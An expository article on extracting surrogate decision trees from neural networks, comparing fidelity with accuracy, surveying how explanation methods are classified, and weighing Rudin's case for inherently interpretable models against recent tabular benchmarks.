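# Explaining neural networks with surrogate decision trees, and testing whether people understand them

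## What a surrogate explanation is and what it has to achieve

In machine learning, a surrogate explanation is a simple model that imitates a complicated one. People who cannot follow the complicated model, often a neural network, read the simple one instead. The simple model is often a decision tree, a branching series of tests that ends in an answer. Researchers have extracted decision trees from neural networks since the 1990s, and they now also extract them from other opaque models, such as random forests, which combine the votes of many trees.

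### Networks, black boxes and trees

A neural network turns a list of numbers into an output by passing them through layers of small computing units. Suppose a bank trains one on past loan applications. The inputs encode income, credit history, the size of the loan and so on, and the output is a score between 0 and 1, with the bank lending when the score exceeds 0.5. Each unit multiplies every number that reaches it by a weight, adds up the products together with a constant (the bias), and squashes the sum with a fixed curve. For the logistic curve, a common choice that Craven (1996), in *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks*, describes, unit $i$ produces

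$$a_i = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\sum_j w_{ij} a_j + \theta_i)}}$$

where the $a_j$ are the incoming numbers, the $w_{ij}$ are the weights and $\theta_i$ is the bias. Training runs past cases through the network and shifts the weights, a little at a time, in the direction that reduces the error.

Each step of this arithmetic is simple, but the whole is hard to follow because there are so many steps and they depend on one another. Craven put a typical network of 1996 at hundreds or thousands of weights, and large networks today have billions. The middle layers also mix the inputs, so a larger loan might lower one applicant's score and raise another's. An idea that a loan officer would recognise, such as "overstretched", may correspond to a pattern across dozens of units rather than to any single unit.

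A black-box model is a model whose workings a person cannot follow. According to Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, a model can be a black box because its function is too complicated for anyone to comprehend or because its owner keeps it proprietary. COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to estimate whether someone will be arrested again, is a black box because it is proprietary. Many extraction methods work in either situation, since they only require putting cases in and recording what comes out.

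A decision tree classifies a case by a sequence of tests, from a root to a leaf that holds the answer. Here is an invented one for loans, with three tests:

```
Clean credit history?
├─ no  → refuse
└─ yes → Income of 30,000 or more?
         ├─ yes → grant
         └─ no  → Second earner on the application?
                  ├─ yes → grant
                  └─ no  → refuse
```

For an applicant with a clean credit history, an income of 24,000 and no second earner, the root test gives "yes" and leads to the income test. The income is too low, so the next test is whether there is a second earner. There is none, and the path ends at "refuse". Written as a rule, this path is "if the history is clean, the income is under 30,000 and there is no second earner, then refuse". The rule also gives the applicant some advice, since another 6,000 of income or a second earner would have reversed the decision.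 The whole tree can be written as four such rules, one for each leaf. In *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models*, Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues (2018) list trees, rules and linear models as the small set of model types that the field recognises as easy for people to understand.

### Making a surrogate

A surrogate is a simpler model trained to reproduce the outputs of a black-box model so that people can inspect it. The loan tree is a surrogate if the bank fitted it to its network's answers rather than to the true outcomes of past loans, which would make it an ordinary classifier unrelated to any network. *ReasonX* (2026) builds a surrogate in five lines of code, which create a network, train it, collect its predicted labels for the training data, set up a tree of at most three levels, and fit the tree to the predicted labels instead of the original ones.

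Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, write the general problem as

$$\min_{g \in \mathcal{G}} \; L(g, h) + \lambda R(g)$$

Here $h$ is the black-box model and $g$ is a candidate surrogate from a readable family $\mathcal{G}$, such as trees. $L$ measures how much the outputs of $g$ differ from those of $h$, $R$ grows with the size of $g$, and $\lambda$ sets how much mismatch is acceptable in exchange for a smaller tree. The formula does not include the true answers, so if the network rejects an applicant who would have repaid, a good surrogate rejects that applicant too. For the same reason, *From Abductive Explanations to Global Logical Rules for Node Classification in SGCs* (2026) treats any disagreement between tree and model as a deficiency of the tree.

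The loan tree covers every possible applicant, so it is a global explanation, one that describes a model's behaviour over all inputs. A local explanation describes the model's behaviour around one input. LIME, a well-known local method, generates slightly altered copies of a single case and fits a small surrogate to the model's outputs on those copies (*Surrogate Graph Partitioning for Spatial Prediction*, 2025). In *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017) point out that someone who checks a model through local explanations must check every prediction separately, whereas a global tree lets them check the whole model in one inspection. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) warns that a global surrogate may smooth away regions where the model behaves differently. The older literature used "local" in another sense. In Craven's thesis, a local method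 extracts rules for each unit inside the network and then combines them.

### Accuracy and fidelity

Accuracy is the share of cases on which a model gives the true answer. Fidelity is the share of cases on which the surrogate gives the same output as the black-box model. For a tree $T$, a network $f$ and a set of $n$ test cases $x_1, \dots, x_n$ that took no part in the training,

$$\text{fidelity} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}[\,T(x_i) = f(x_i)\,]$$

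where the bracket counts 1 if the two outputs agree and 0 if they differ. To get accuracy, replace $f(x_i)$ with the true answer.

A tree's fidelity to a network can differ from its accuracy. For example, if a network is right on 8 of 10 loan cases and a tree agrees with it on 9, the tree's fidelity is 90 percent. Its accuracy depends on the one case where they disagree. Since the only possible answers are grant and refuse, one of them must be right on that case. If it is the tree, the tree is right on 9 cases in total, and if it is the network, the tree is right on only 7.

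The general rule for two classes follows directly. Let $u$ be the share of cases where tree and network disagree and the network is wrong, and $v$ the share where they disagree and the network is right. Then

$$\text{accuracy}(T) = \text{accuracy}(f) + u - v, \qquad u + v = 1 - \text{fidelity}$$

With three or more classes the tree and the network can both be wrong in different ways, and the equation no longer holds.

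The same calculation can be applied to published figures. Craven and Shavlik, in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, trained networks to diagnose heart disease and extracted trees from them with TREPAN, an algorithm that queries the network. The networks were right on 84.5 percent of test cases and the trees on 81.8 percent, and the trees gave the same answer as the networks on 94.1 percent. The trees were therefore wrong in most of the 5.9 percent of cases where the two disagreed: the network was right in about 4.3 percent of all cases and the tree in 1.6 percent, which accounts for the 2.7-point difference in accuracy.

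On another of their tasks, recognising promoters in DNA, the trees classified 87.6 percent of cases correctly but agreed with the networks on only 85.7 percent. High accuracy is therefore poor evidence that a surrogate is faithful to the model it is supposed to describe.

### Why people extract trees

One reason to build a surrogate is to audit a proprietary score. Outsiders can often obtain only a set of cases with their scores. In *Distill-and-Compare*, Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2017) used such data on COMPAS and on Lending Club loans. They trained one transparent model to mimic the scores and another to predict the real outcomes, then looked for differences between the two models. They also devised a test for missing features, which indicated that the public COMPAS data probably lack at least one that the score uses.

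Developers use surrogates to debug models. Guidotti and colleagues describe an image classifier that distinguished wolves from huskies by the snow in the background, a fault that measuring accuracy on similar photographs would not expose. Bastani and colleagues extracted a tree from a random forest that predicts diabetes risk and found a causal problem in the model, which a physician confirmed.

Scientists may hope to learn about their subject from a trained model. Craven argues that a model can pick up relationships in the data whose importance nobody had recognised, but that people can review them only if the model is readable.

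The European Union's data protection regulation entitles people affected by certain automated decisions to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Legal scholars disagree on how much this requires, but Confalonieri, Weyde and colleagues (2021), in *Using ontologies to enhance human understandability of global post-hoc explanations*, note that many read it as a right to an explanation.

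The practice grew out of work on rule extraction in the late 1980s and the 1990s. In 1988 Saito and Nakano published one of the earliest methods, which searched for if-then rules that a network with yes/no inputs obeys. Each input can appear in a rule as "yes", appear as "no" or be left out, so there are $3^n$ possible rules for $n$ inputs, or about 3.5 billion for twenty. Saito and Nakano kept the search manageable by limiting the number of conditions in a rule and skipping combinations that never occurred in the training data. A few years later, Craven and Shavlik treated extraction as a learning problem and trained a tree to reproduce the network's outputs. Later work on surrogate trees adopted their choice of a tree.

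### Three claims that a surrogate has to support

Anyone who relies on a surrogate tree accepts three claims: that the tree matches the network, that people can read the tree, and that reading it helps them understand or use the network. Each claim needs different evidence. Measuring the tree's fidelity on new cases gives evidence about the first. To test the second, researchers have to show people the tree and ask them questions about it. Confalonieri and colleagues, for instance, asked participants to work out from a tree whether a bank would lend to a man with two children and an income above €50,000. (Working out a model's output in this way is called simulatability, one of several tests of understanding.) To test the third, researchers have to find out whether reading the tree helps people predict the network's outputs, find its faults or make better decisions about it.

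Much of the literature does not test whether people understand the explanations. Craven and Shavlik called comprehensibility "problematic to measure" and used the number of nodes and symbols in their trees as a proxy. More than twenty years later, Guidotti and colleagues found that none of the works they reviewed reported real experiments on how long an explanation takes to understand.

A tree can have perfect fidelity, matching its network on every input, and still be unreadable. For example, a network might grant a loan exactly when an odd number of ten yes/no conditions hold. Changing any one condition changes the output, so every path through an exact tree must test all ten, and the tree needs $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ leaves. A reader could follow one applicant through the ten tests but would be unlikely to discover the one-sentence rule from the drawing. Real networks seldom compute functions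 like this, but Craven and Shavlik warned that in some domains only a very large tree will describe a network with high fidelity, and they capped their own trees at 15 internal nodes.

A surrogate tree's readability is not evidence that it matches the network. *Single Tree Approximation*, an online entry on extracted trees by Pratesi and Guidotti, presents a small tree for heart disease as TREPAN's output and concludes from it that the black box first uses the resting ECG, and then factors such as sex or cholesterol. This appears to be a tree that Craven drew for his thesis, with the same root, the same three ECG values and the same further tests. Craven states in a footnote that no learning algorithm produced that tree and that he made it up for teaching. If the two are the same, the tree was never extracted from a network.

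A surrogate can also match a model closely and be easy to read, yet still give people the wrong idea of how the model works. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020), in *How do I fool you?*, built a bail model that used race and gender, then wrote several sets of if-then rules to explain it. They showed 41 law students either the model itself or one of the explanations, and asked whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it. Of those who saw the model, 9.1 percent said yes. Another group saw rules that left out race and gender and used past jail terms and missed court dates instead. These rules agreed with the model on 98.2 percent of cases, and 88 percent of the group said yes. The students could read the rules, since the reasons they gave were mainly about whether race and gender appeared. Each of the four conditions had only about ten students, the explanations were rule sets rather than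 trees, and the researchers set out to mislead. The experiment shows that a closely matching, readable explanation can mislead people, but not how often this happens by accident.

Suppose two features, $x_1$ and $x_2$, always have the same value in the data. The model answers "risky" when $x_2 \geq 0$, and the explanation answers "risky" when $x_1 \geq 0$. They agree on every case, so fidelity is perfect, but the explanation names a feature the model does not use. Correlations in real data are looser, but they can be strong enough for a surrogate to replace race with other facts about a defendant. Rudin describes the reverse error, in which a surrogate can imitate a recidivism model well with a rule about race that the model does not contain, because age and criminal history correlate with race.

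Bastani and colleagues wrote in 2017 that a tree which approximates a model well "mirrors the computation" inside it. A later paper, also co-written by Osbert Bastani, shows that this claim is too strong, because fidelity measures only how closely the tree's outputs match the model's, and two models can reach the same outputs from different features.

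## The main surveys of explanation methods and how they classify surrogates

Fidelity compares only the outputs of a tree and a network, but some extraction methods also use the weights inside the network. An influential 1995 survey classified methods mainly by how much of the network's inside they use. Later surveys classify them by what the explanation is about, what steps lead to it and, most recently, whether the surrogate comes with a guarantee. Surrogate trees are grouped differently under each of these criteria, so a reader who looks for them under one name will miss some.

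### Rule extraction in the 1990s

Andrews, Diederich and Tickle (1995), in *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules*, reviewed the methods then available for turning a trained network into rules. They thought people might never get the full benefit of neural networks without some form of explanation. *Eclectic Extraction of Propositional Rules from Neural Networks* (2011) lists the five criteria in their taxonomy: the language of the rules, the quality of the rules, the computing effort, the method's portability to other networks, and its translucency, which is how much of the network's internal structure the method uses. The terms decompositional, pedagogical and eclectic, which are still in use, classify methods by translucency.

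A decompositional method derives rules from the individual units of a network and then combines them. Suppose the loan network consisted of one unit with three yes/no inputs, where yes counts as 1 and no as 0. The weights are 4 for a clean credit history, 2 for an income of at least 30,000 and 2 for a second earner, and the bias is −5. The unit's output exceeds 0.5 exactly when the weighted sum, including the bias, is above zero. A clean history and either one of the other conditions give 4 + 2 − 5 = 1, which is enough. The other two conditions without a clean history give 2 + 2 − 5 = −1, which is not. The unit therefore grants a loan when the history is clean and at least one of the other two conditions holds, which is the rule that the loan tree expressed.

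SUBSET, which *X-TREPAN* (2015) gives as an example of a decompositional algorithm, searches for combinations of this kind. In a network with several layers, the rules for a later unit refer to earlier units and have to be rewritten in terms of the inputs. *Explanation Methods in Deep Learning* (2018) describes a 2016 method by Zilke and colleagues that extracts rules for each layer of a deep network and then merges them.

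A pedagogical method ignores the weights and uses the network as an oracle, sending it chosen inputs and learning from the labels it returns. The network above has three yes/no inputs, so only eight different applicants are possible. Sending it all eight would produce three grants and five refusals, and the same rule would follow from that list. The BIO-RE algorithm works this way, but with thirty inputs the list would have more than a billion rows. Other pedagogical methods, including TREPAN, use only a sample.

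Eclectic methods combine the two approaches. For instance, a method could use the weights to find the inputs that matter, then query the network about only those inputs. In practice, the line between eclectic and pedagogical methods is not strict. Li, Song and colleagues (2022) surveyed thirty years of attempts to combine networks with trees, and they classify one method as pedagogical even though it removes unimportant input units from the network before growing a tree.

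This scheme included comprehensibility from the start, but listing it did not provide a way to measure it. *Understanding the data*, an online guide to neural rule extraction, lists accuracy, fidelity, comprehensibility and consistency as aspects of rule quality. (Rules are consistent if networks trained separately on the same task yield rules that classify new cases the same way.)

In a follow-up, *Truth will come to light*, Tickle, Andrews and colleagues (1998) noted that most techniques still extracted rules from feedforward networks, in which signals run only from input to output. Burkart and Huber (2020), in *A Survey on the Explainability of Supervised Machine Learning*, use the old terms in a table of 42 rule-extraction methods that covers random forests and support vector machines as well as networks. They classify 19 of the methods as pedagogical and only one as eclectic.

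### Four problems instead of one

By 2018 researchers were also trying to explain image and text classifiers, for which if-then rules are often unsuitable. Guidotti and colleagues therefore sorted methods first by the problem each one solves, then by the types of explanation, black box and data.

In the model explanation problem, someone has a black box $b$ and a dataset $D$ and wants a readable model that imitates $b$ everywhere. Guidotti and colleagues write the task as finding a function $f$ with

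$$f(b, D) = c_g$$

where $c_g$ is a comprehensible global predictor, such as the loan tree. A second function then derives the explanation from $c_g$. For a tree this step is trivial, since the tree is the explanation.

The outcome explanation problem is to give the reasons for one decision, such as the refusal of a particular loan applicant, and a predictor that is readable around that case is enough. The inspection problem is to show some aspect of the black box's behaviour in a picture or text, without building a model that imitates it. An example is a plot of how the loan score changes as income rises. The transparent design problem is to train a readable model directly on the data, with no black box involved.

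This scheme includes the 1995 distinction as a column in a table. Guidotti and colleagues call a method generalizable if it only queries the black box, which is what "pedagogical" meant. TREPAN was designed for neural networks, but it doesn't depend on the network's internals, so it could also explain a random forest.

Guidotti and colleagues are less reliable on the older work. They write that the methods in the 1995 survey depend on a specific black box and cannot transfer to others, and they present a 1994 method by Craven and Shavlik as typical. Yet *Explanation Methods in Deep Learning* credits that 1994 work with introducing the pedagogical approach, which works with any model. The second account is better, because Guidotti and colleagues themselves describe the 1994 method as building rules from the network's outputs for training cases and randomly generated ones.

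Most surrogate trees in their catalogue, twelve in total, fall under model explanation. Four explain neural networks, seven explain ensembles of trees, and one, PALM, explains any black box. PALM uses a tree to divide the training data into parts and fits a separate model to each part, and those models need not be simple. The other eleven work on tables of data rather than images or text.

A thirteenth surrogate tree, TreeView, is classified under inspection rather than model explanation. TreeView groups the features that a deep network has learned, trains a random forest to predict the groups, and draws one tree that approximates the result. Because this tree imitates a black box, TreeView would fit the definition of model explanation at least as well.

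Guidotti and colleagues set aside two questions for lack of literature: whether one can query the black box at will or has only a fixed set of its decisions, and whether one knows all the features it uses. Both matter to anyone who wants a surrogate. An outsider who cannot submit inputs to the black box cannot use a pedagogical method that generates its own. Tan and colleagues were in this position when they audited COMPAS.

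A later survey, *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (2021), keeps the distinction between explaining a model, explaining an outcome and inspecting a black box, but groups the methods by data type. This makes it easier for readers who already have a dataset, such as a table of loan applications, to find the methods that apply to it.

### The general surveys of 2018 to 2020

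Adadi and Berrada wrote *Peeking Inside the Black-Box* (2018) as an entry point for researchers and practitioners new to explainable AI. Burkart and Huber describe it as a non-technical overview. It covers the main approaches, trends and research directions at the time, but a reader who wants to know how to build a surrogate will need another source.

Barredo Arrieta and colleagues cover similar material in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019; journal version 2020). They trace the problem of explanation to techniques such as ensembles and deep networks, which do not work with symbols that people can read. Their main addition is to define explainability relative to an audience, so the same tree may explain a model to its developer but not to a loan applicant. They classify surrogates as "explanation by simplification".

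Burkart and Huber give the most exact account of how surrogates relate to other explanation methods. They cover only supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, and mainly data in tables. They distinguish five ways to get an explanation. The first is to train a readable model from the start. Two others describe a black box directly, either as a whole or for a single prediction. The last two fit a surrogate to the black box, either to the whole model or around a single prediction.

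Both kinds of surrogate solve the same problem, which is Vidal and Ferry's formula without the penalty for size and with the set of cases $\mathcal{X}$ written out:

$$w^* = \arg\min_{w \in \mathcal{I}} \frac{1}{|\mathcal{X}|} \sum_{x \in \mathcal{X}} S(w(x), b(x))$$

Here $b$ is the black box, $w$ is a candidate from the readable family $\mathcal{I}$, and $S$ is the penalty for a mismatch. If $S$ is 1 for a mismatch and 0 for a match, the best surrogate has the highest fidelity on $\mathcal{X}$. The set $\mathcal{X}$ is the training data or another representative sample of inputs for a global surrogate, and a neighbourhood of one input for a local surrogate.

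The choice of $\mathcal{X}$ is thus the only formal difference between a global tree and a local one. A fidelity figure measures agreement with the network only on the chosen $\mathcal{X}$. For example, a surrogate fitted only to applicants with clean credit histories and incomes near 24,000 could match the network on all of them by testing only for a second earner. Applied to everyone, it would approve people with bad credit histories whom the network rejects.

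Burkart and Huber also describe training a network so that it is easier to imitate. Wu and colleagues added a term to the training objective that pushes the network towards functions a small tree can approximate, and Schaaf and Huber later found a faster variant. Usually, a tree is fitted only after the network has been trained, and a readable tree may not fit it well.

### What surveys list under surrogates in 2026

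Vidal and Ferry approach explanation from combinatorial optimization, the study of how to find the best option in a finite but often very large set. They divide explanations into four families: those that identify features sufficient to keep or change a prediction, those that give each feature a score, those that point to similar training cases, and surrogates. Because they focus on what can be proved about each family, they split surrogates in a way that the earlier surveys did not.

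Empirical surrogates, as Vidal and Ferry call them, agree with the black box on a finite set of cases as closely as the fitting allows. This category includes TREPAN and distillation, in which a simpler model learns from the outputs of a larger one. Faithful surrogates agree with the black box on every possible input. For a random forest or a boosted ensemble, an algorithm by Vidal and Schiffer builds the smallest single tree that gives identical outputs. This can take a lot of computation, because even deciding whether a given tree is equivalent to a given ensemble is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in all cases. Vidal and Ferry mention a compromise that requires exact agreement only in the regions where realistic inputs lie.

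The last group consists of hybrids, in which a readable model handles the cases it can and passes the rest to a black box. Researchers in this area define "transparency" as the share of cases that the readable part handles. This is an odd use of the word, since a hybrid can have 80 percent transparency even if nobody has tested whether people understand its readable part. Hybrids also stretch the meaning of "surrogate", because in many of them the readable part makes some of the decisions itself, whereas TREPAN's tree only describes the network's decisions.

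Another survey, *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (Palar, Saves and colleagues, 2026), uses "surrogate" in a different sense. In engineering, a surrogate is a fast statistical model that stands in for a slow computer simulation, for example of the air flow around a wing. Engineers build it to save computing time and don't expect to read it, and it is often a black box itself.

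Palar and colleagues survey methods for explaining such stand-ins. In their field the surrogate is what needs explaining, and they explicitly distinguish it from the interpretable proxies of machine learning. A search for recent work on "surrogate models" will turn up a large engineering literature with little bearing on readable trees.

### Where the taxonomies disagree

The table shows where three familiar methods fall in three of the taxonomies. A saliency map highlights the parts of an input, such as the pixels of a photograph, that contributed most to the output. The saliency map's entries in the last two columns follow from how the surveys define their categories.

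| Method | Guidotti and colleagues | Burkart and Huber | Vidal and Ferry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global tree (TREPAN) | Model explanation | Global surrogate | Empirical surrogate |
| Local linear model (LIME) | Outcome explanation | Local surrogate | Empirical surrogate |
| Saliency map | Outcome explanation | Direct explanation of one prediction | Feature attribution |

The surveys disagree about how to classify LIME. Guidotti and colleagues group it with saliency maps because both explain a single prediction, while Vidal and Ferry group it with TREPAN because both train a simple model to imitate a complicated one. Vidal and Ferry's choice contradicts their introduction, which describes that group as global surrogates that approximate a black box across the entire range of inputs.

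Burkart and Huber avoid the problem by recording scope and means separately. Their scheme is the best of the three for somebody interested in surrogates, because the two properties need different checks. A global tree and a local linear model both make predictions, so one can measure the fidelity of each, though over different sets of inputs. A saliency map makes no predictions, so the share of cases on which it agrees with the network is undefined.

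Even so, their scheme does not classify every method clearly. SHAP, a popular method, divides a prediction among the features using the Shapley value from game theory, which is a feature's average contribution over all the combinations of other features it could join. Burkart and Huber call SHAP a local surrogate but elsewhere give Shapley values as an example of direct explanation. Vidal and Ferry class Shapley values as feature attribution.

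The confusion arises because SHAP produces a set of scores, but its common version computes them by fitting a simple model to the black box's outputs. Exact Shapley values for $p$ features require $2^p$ combinations, so this version samples some of them and estimates the values with a weighted linear regression. Guidotti and colleagues have a similar difficulty classifying integrated gradients, a method that credits a deep network's prediction to its input features. They put it under inspection and saliency maps under outcome explanation, although the results of integrated gradients for a photograph can be drawn as a saliency map.

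### Human understanding in the surveys, and Miller's different starting point

None of these taxonomies has a category for explanations that people have been shown to understand. Guidotti and colleagues conclude that researchers have not agreed on what an explanation is, and that no work seriously tries to quantify how comprehensible one is to people. They add that any such measure would have to account for the reader's expertise and available time. Someone facing an imminent disaster needs a simpler explanation than a loan officer who has more time, and an expert may prefer a larger model to a smaller one.

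Burkart and Huber write that explainability is complicated to measure because it is subjective. Citing Adadi and Berrada, they add that training can produce different models from the same data, and that the explanations will then differ too. They discuss several ways of testing explanations with people. In their own example, they train two trees, of depth two and three, on measurements of iris flowers and state that the trees "clearly illustrate" that a tree of this size is comprehensible, but they report no test of that claim. They also treat fidelity as proof of understanding when they write that a global surrogate makes it possible to understand a black box if it accurately reproduces the black box's predictions.

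Vidal and Ferry acknowledge that there is no consensus on what makes a model interpretable, and use size, such as the number of leaves or features, as a practical substitute. This is reasonable for their purpose because an optimization algorithm needs a measurable quantity. Palar and colleagues look to interactive graphics to make explanations intuitive for engineers.

Miller (2019), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, reviewed psychological studies of what people regard as a good explanation. In Burkart and Huber's summary, such an explanation is contrastive, meaning it tells the listener why one thing happened rather than another. It is also short, selective, and suited to the listener's knowledge and social situation, and it appeals to causes, which people find more helpful than probabilities.

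The loan tree refuses an applicant with a clean credit history, an income of 24,000 and no second earner, and the path to that refusal contains all three conditions. If the applicant asks why the bank refused the loan rather than granting it, the clean history is irrelevant, and either of the other two conditions would be enough of an answer. Someone has to choose between them, because the tree only lists the conditions. A loan officer who knew that the applicant's partner had just found work would mention only the lack of a second earner.

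Miller's findings apply most directly to outcome explanation, where a person asks about a particular decision. The complete tree is still useful for other purposes. For example, an auditor checking whether a score uses race anywhere needs to see every branch, because a short answer chosen for the listener could omit the branch that uses it.

Designing explanations to match what people like is also risky. Burkart and Huber list the finding that people rate an explanation more highly when it confirms what they already believe. This makes the explanation more plausible, meaning that people are more willing to accept it, whether or not it is faithful or they have understood it. The misleading rules in Lakkaraju and Bastani's bail experiment were plausible in this sense.

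## Deciding between a surrogate and a simple model used directly

Most of the methods in these surveys start from an already trained black box. Rudin argues that for decisions that deeply affect people's lives, such as bail or medical treatment, organisations should instead use an inherently interpretable model, meaning one simple enough for people to read as it stands and accurate enough to use directly for the decision. The bank would train a small tree on the true outcomes of past loans and use that tree, rather than a neural network, to decide on new loans.

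The argument for using a simple model directly is that a surrogate must be wrong somewhere, since one that matched the black box everywhere could replace it. Simple models also often predict about as well as complex ones on structured data with meaningful features, such as age or income. On such data, a black box with a surrogate brings a risk of false explanations and little extra accuracy, so by this argument the simple model is the better choice when the stakes are high.

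### Whether a surrogate must be wrong

Rudin considers a surrogate that agrees with the black box on 90 percent of cases, so a tenth of its explanations are wrong. Rudin concludes that people can trust neither the explanations nor the black box, because they cannot tell which explanations are correct.

That conclusion is slightly hasty, because the bank can run both models on the applicant and withhold the tree's explanation if they disagree. This check will not catch a tree that reaches the same answer as the original model for a different reason, like the surrogate that used race when the recidivism model used age and criminal history. At least ten percent of the tree's explanations are therefore wrong.

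Some surrogates match the original model exactly, such as Vidal and Schiffer's single trees, which reproduce a random forest's predictions on every input. If such a tree is small enough to read, it makes the forest redundant, as Rudin says. But small trees extracted from neural networks usually disagree with the network on some cases.

Disagreement between the tree and the network matters more for some uses of the tree than for others. A developer looking for faults can check each suspicion against the network, so a false lead only wastes time. A refused applicant who wants to know the reason can't check the tree's explanation this way.

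### What a simple model costs in accuracy

Rudin calls it a "myth" that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict. One of her examples is a list of three rules that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested within two years. It predicts arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three prior offences. On data from Broward County, Florida, its error rates were similar to those of COMPAS, which takes more than 130 inputs. Longer forms are also more likely to contain typing mistakes. If clerks mistype 1 percent of entries, 73 percent of 130-entry forms contain at least one mistake ($1 - 0.99^{130}$), compared with about 3 percent of three-entry forms.

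In another example, Rudin's team predicted failures in New York's power grid from messy records that went back to the 1890s. On a fixed dataset, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1 percent. But because the team could interpret the simple models, it found problems in the data, and correcting those problems improved the predictions significantly.

Single trees do less well in recent comparisons. Pollack, Daillak and colleagues (2026), in *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?*, predicted whether a patient would accept a deceased donor's kidney within the first hundred offers. On 21,574 test kidneys, a single tree was right 78.8 percent of the time and a random forest 80.1 percent. XGBoost, which adds up many trees that each correct the errors of the earlier ones, reached 81.5 percent. It was right about roughly 580 more kidneys than the single tree, even though that tree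 had at least 63 leaves and so was not small.

*XNNTab* (2025) compares models on seven datasets by macro F1, a score from 0 to 1 that gives rare classes the same weight as common ones. Single trees scored below XGBoost on all seven, by 0.015 to 0.19, with a median gap of 0.042. They scored below an ordinary neural network on all seven too, by a median of 0.026, but beat the random forest on two.

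Rudin would object to some of these comparisons. The kidney tree came from CART, an algorithm published in 1984 that is greedy, which means that it picks the best single test at each step and never reconsiders. Suppose borrowers repay exactly when one of two conditions holds but not both. Neither test is any use alone, so a greedy algorithm has no reason to choose either, although a tree that uses both would be perfect. Newer algorithms search for the best tree as a whole. Rudin writes their task as

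$$\min_{f \in \mathcal{F}} \; \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}[\,f(x_i) \neq y_i\,] + \lambda \cdot \text{size}(f)$$

This is like Vidal and Ferry's formula for a surrogate, but it uses the true answers $y_i$ instead of the black box's outputs. If size is the number of leaves and $\lambda$ is 0.01, an extra leaf is worth adding only if it corrects at least 1 percent of the training cases.

Searching for an optimal tree takes a lot of computation. *Near Optimal Decision Trees in a SPLIT Second* (2025) shortens the search by trying all combinations of tests only in the upper levels and growing the rest greedily, because greedy choices do less damage near the leaves. According to Vidal and Ferry, several studies found that optimal trees were a few percentage points more accurate than greedy ones on new cases. A gain of that size could close the gap on the kidney data, but not a gap of 19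 points. Vidal and Ferry add that single trees, optimal or not, are "rarely competitive" on complex prediction tasks.

Other readable models may do better than a tree. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared sixteen interpretable methods on 216 datasets. In classification, no method was consistently best, and a dataset's characteristics did not reliably predict which method would perform best on it. Poor results from one small tree therefore do not show that the task needs a black box.

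*TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025), a public leaderboard, is the largest current comparison of simple and complex models on tabular data. It uses 51 datasets chosen from 1,053 candidates and rates models by Elo, the system used for chess players. A model with a 400-point lead should win on ten datasets for every one it loses. None of the original sixteen models was a single decision tree. The closest readable models are linear models and the explainable boosting machine (EBM), which learns one curve for each feature and adds up the results. The table gives the ratings that *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reported at the end of October 2026, and its last column is calculated from them.

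| Model | Type | Elo | Expected wins against XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular | Tabular foundation model | 1,957 | 97% |
| XGBoost, tuned | Boosted trees | 1,336 | – |
| EBM, tuned | Additive, readable | 1,220 | 34% |
| Linear model, tuned | Readable | 949 | 10% |

A tabular foundation model is a large neural network pretrained on many tables, often artificial ones. For a new table, it predicts each new case by processing it alongside the table's labelled rows. These models now rank highest. In the November standings in *Seldon TFM family* (2026), one of them, LimiX-2-1016, had overtaken another, Kumo-Tabular.

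Elo is based on wins and ignores their margins, which can be small. *Light-Weight Benchmarks Reveal the Hidden Hardware Cost of Zero-Shot Tabular Foundation Models* (2025) found that earlier foundation models typically gained less than one percentage point over boosted trees on four datasets. *Pocket Foundation Models* (Tanna, Bouarour and colleagues, 2026) found a larger gain across 153 datasets. The best foundation model had an average AUC (the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one) of 0.908, compared with 0.876 for the best boosted trees, though the boosted trees weren't tuned for each dataset.

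In *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, Rudin (2025) writes that complex neural networks "haven't made a dent" on many noisy problems. This no longer fits the evidence for tabular data in general. The more modest 2018 claim, that there is often no significant difference, can still be true of a particular dataset, but someone has to test it on that dataset.

### The Rashomon set

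Rudin also has a theoretical reason to expect accurate simple models. In 2001 the statistician Leo Breiman observed that many different models often fit the same data about equally well. He called this the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one crime. The Rashomon set contains all models in a class $\mathcal{F}$ whose error $L$ is within a tolerance $\epsilon$ of the best:

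$$R(\epsilon) = \{\, f \in \mathcal{F} : L(f) \leq \min_{g \in \mathcal{F}} L(g) + \epsilon \,\}$$

If the bank's best model is wrong on 20 percent of loans and the tolerance is one percentage point, the set includes every model that is wrong on at most 21 percent.

The set can be very large. *Be Intentional About Fairness!* (2025) estimates that its size grows as $B^N$, where $N$ is the number of people classified. With a tolerance of 0.02, $B$ was 1.32 on a German credit dataset. For 100 applicants, that gives about a trillion different sets of decisions.

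Rudin argues that such a large set of good models probably contains a simple one. If we picture each model as a point, with similar models close together, a large region of good models that includes a complicated curve also includes smoother versions of it. Noise in the outcomes enlarges the region. When chance affects who repays, complicated models fit random patterns in the training data and do worse on new cases, so they lose their advantage over simple ones.

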